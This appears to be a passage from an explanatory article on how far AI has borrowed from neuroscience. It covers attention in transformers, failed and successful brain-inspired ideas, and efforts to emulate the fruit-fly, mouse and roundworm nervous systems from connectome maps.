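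Attention, the transformer's central operation, owes less to biology. Zador and colleagues call the connection loose, and Fellous and colleagues describe the resemblance to processes in the cortex as rather abstract. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the modern form in 2014 to solve a problem in machine translation, where earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. Shankar and colleagues write that transformers "mirror" the workings of the brain, but that similarity doesn't show that anyone copied the design from the brain.

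Nobody has a good estimate of how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. Etter thinks most AI breakthroughs were somewhat inspired by the brain, but that there is also a long history of failed attempts to use ideas from neuroscience. He believes these attempts often failed because we understand so little about the brain's computations. That may be true, but it makes the value of copying the brain hard to disprove, since any failure can be blamed on researchers not yet understanding the part they copied. Zador and colleagues, who want more funding for such work, acknowledge that the borrowed findings are often decades old. The successful ones were also simple enough to explain in a sentence or two, without the detailed biology that Longs thought might be essential.

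### Copying a whole brain

A few researchers are mapping nervous systems and running the maps as programs, a route that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought would be slow. The largest nervous system they have reproduced this way seems to be the fruit fly's brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map, or connectome, of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of it into a working model. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for firing and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly identified neurons that flies need for feeding.

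The model left out glia, most of the chemistry and any ability to learn, so even an attempt to copy a brain could produce something useful from a very simplified version. Researchers have since run the fly connectome on Loihi 2, an Intel chip with artificial spiking neurons. Fellous and colleagues say this required tediously linking several of the chip's units together, because each has so little memory.

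A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The best maps of mammal brains still cover only fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. The images used to make it took up 1.6 petabytes. A whole mouse brain is around 500 times as large. At the same resolution, images of a human brain would fill nearly 2 million petabytes.

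Participants in the workshop behind Fellous and colleagues' paper hoped for a working copy of a fully mapped mouse brain within 5 years, a monkey's within 10 and a human's in 20 or more. They warn that their five-year aims may be too optimistic and the longer ones too cautious. Progress on a much smaller animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, has been discouraging. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but simulations still do not reproduce everything the worm does. As Allen and Greaves said, a wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or what each cell does with its inputs. They were right to expect this work to go slowly, and meanwhile other engineers built language models without waiting for it.
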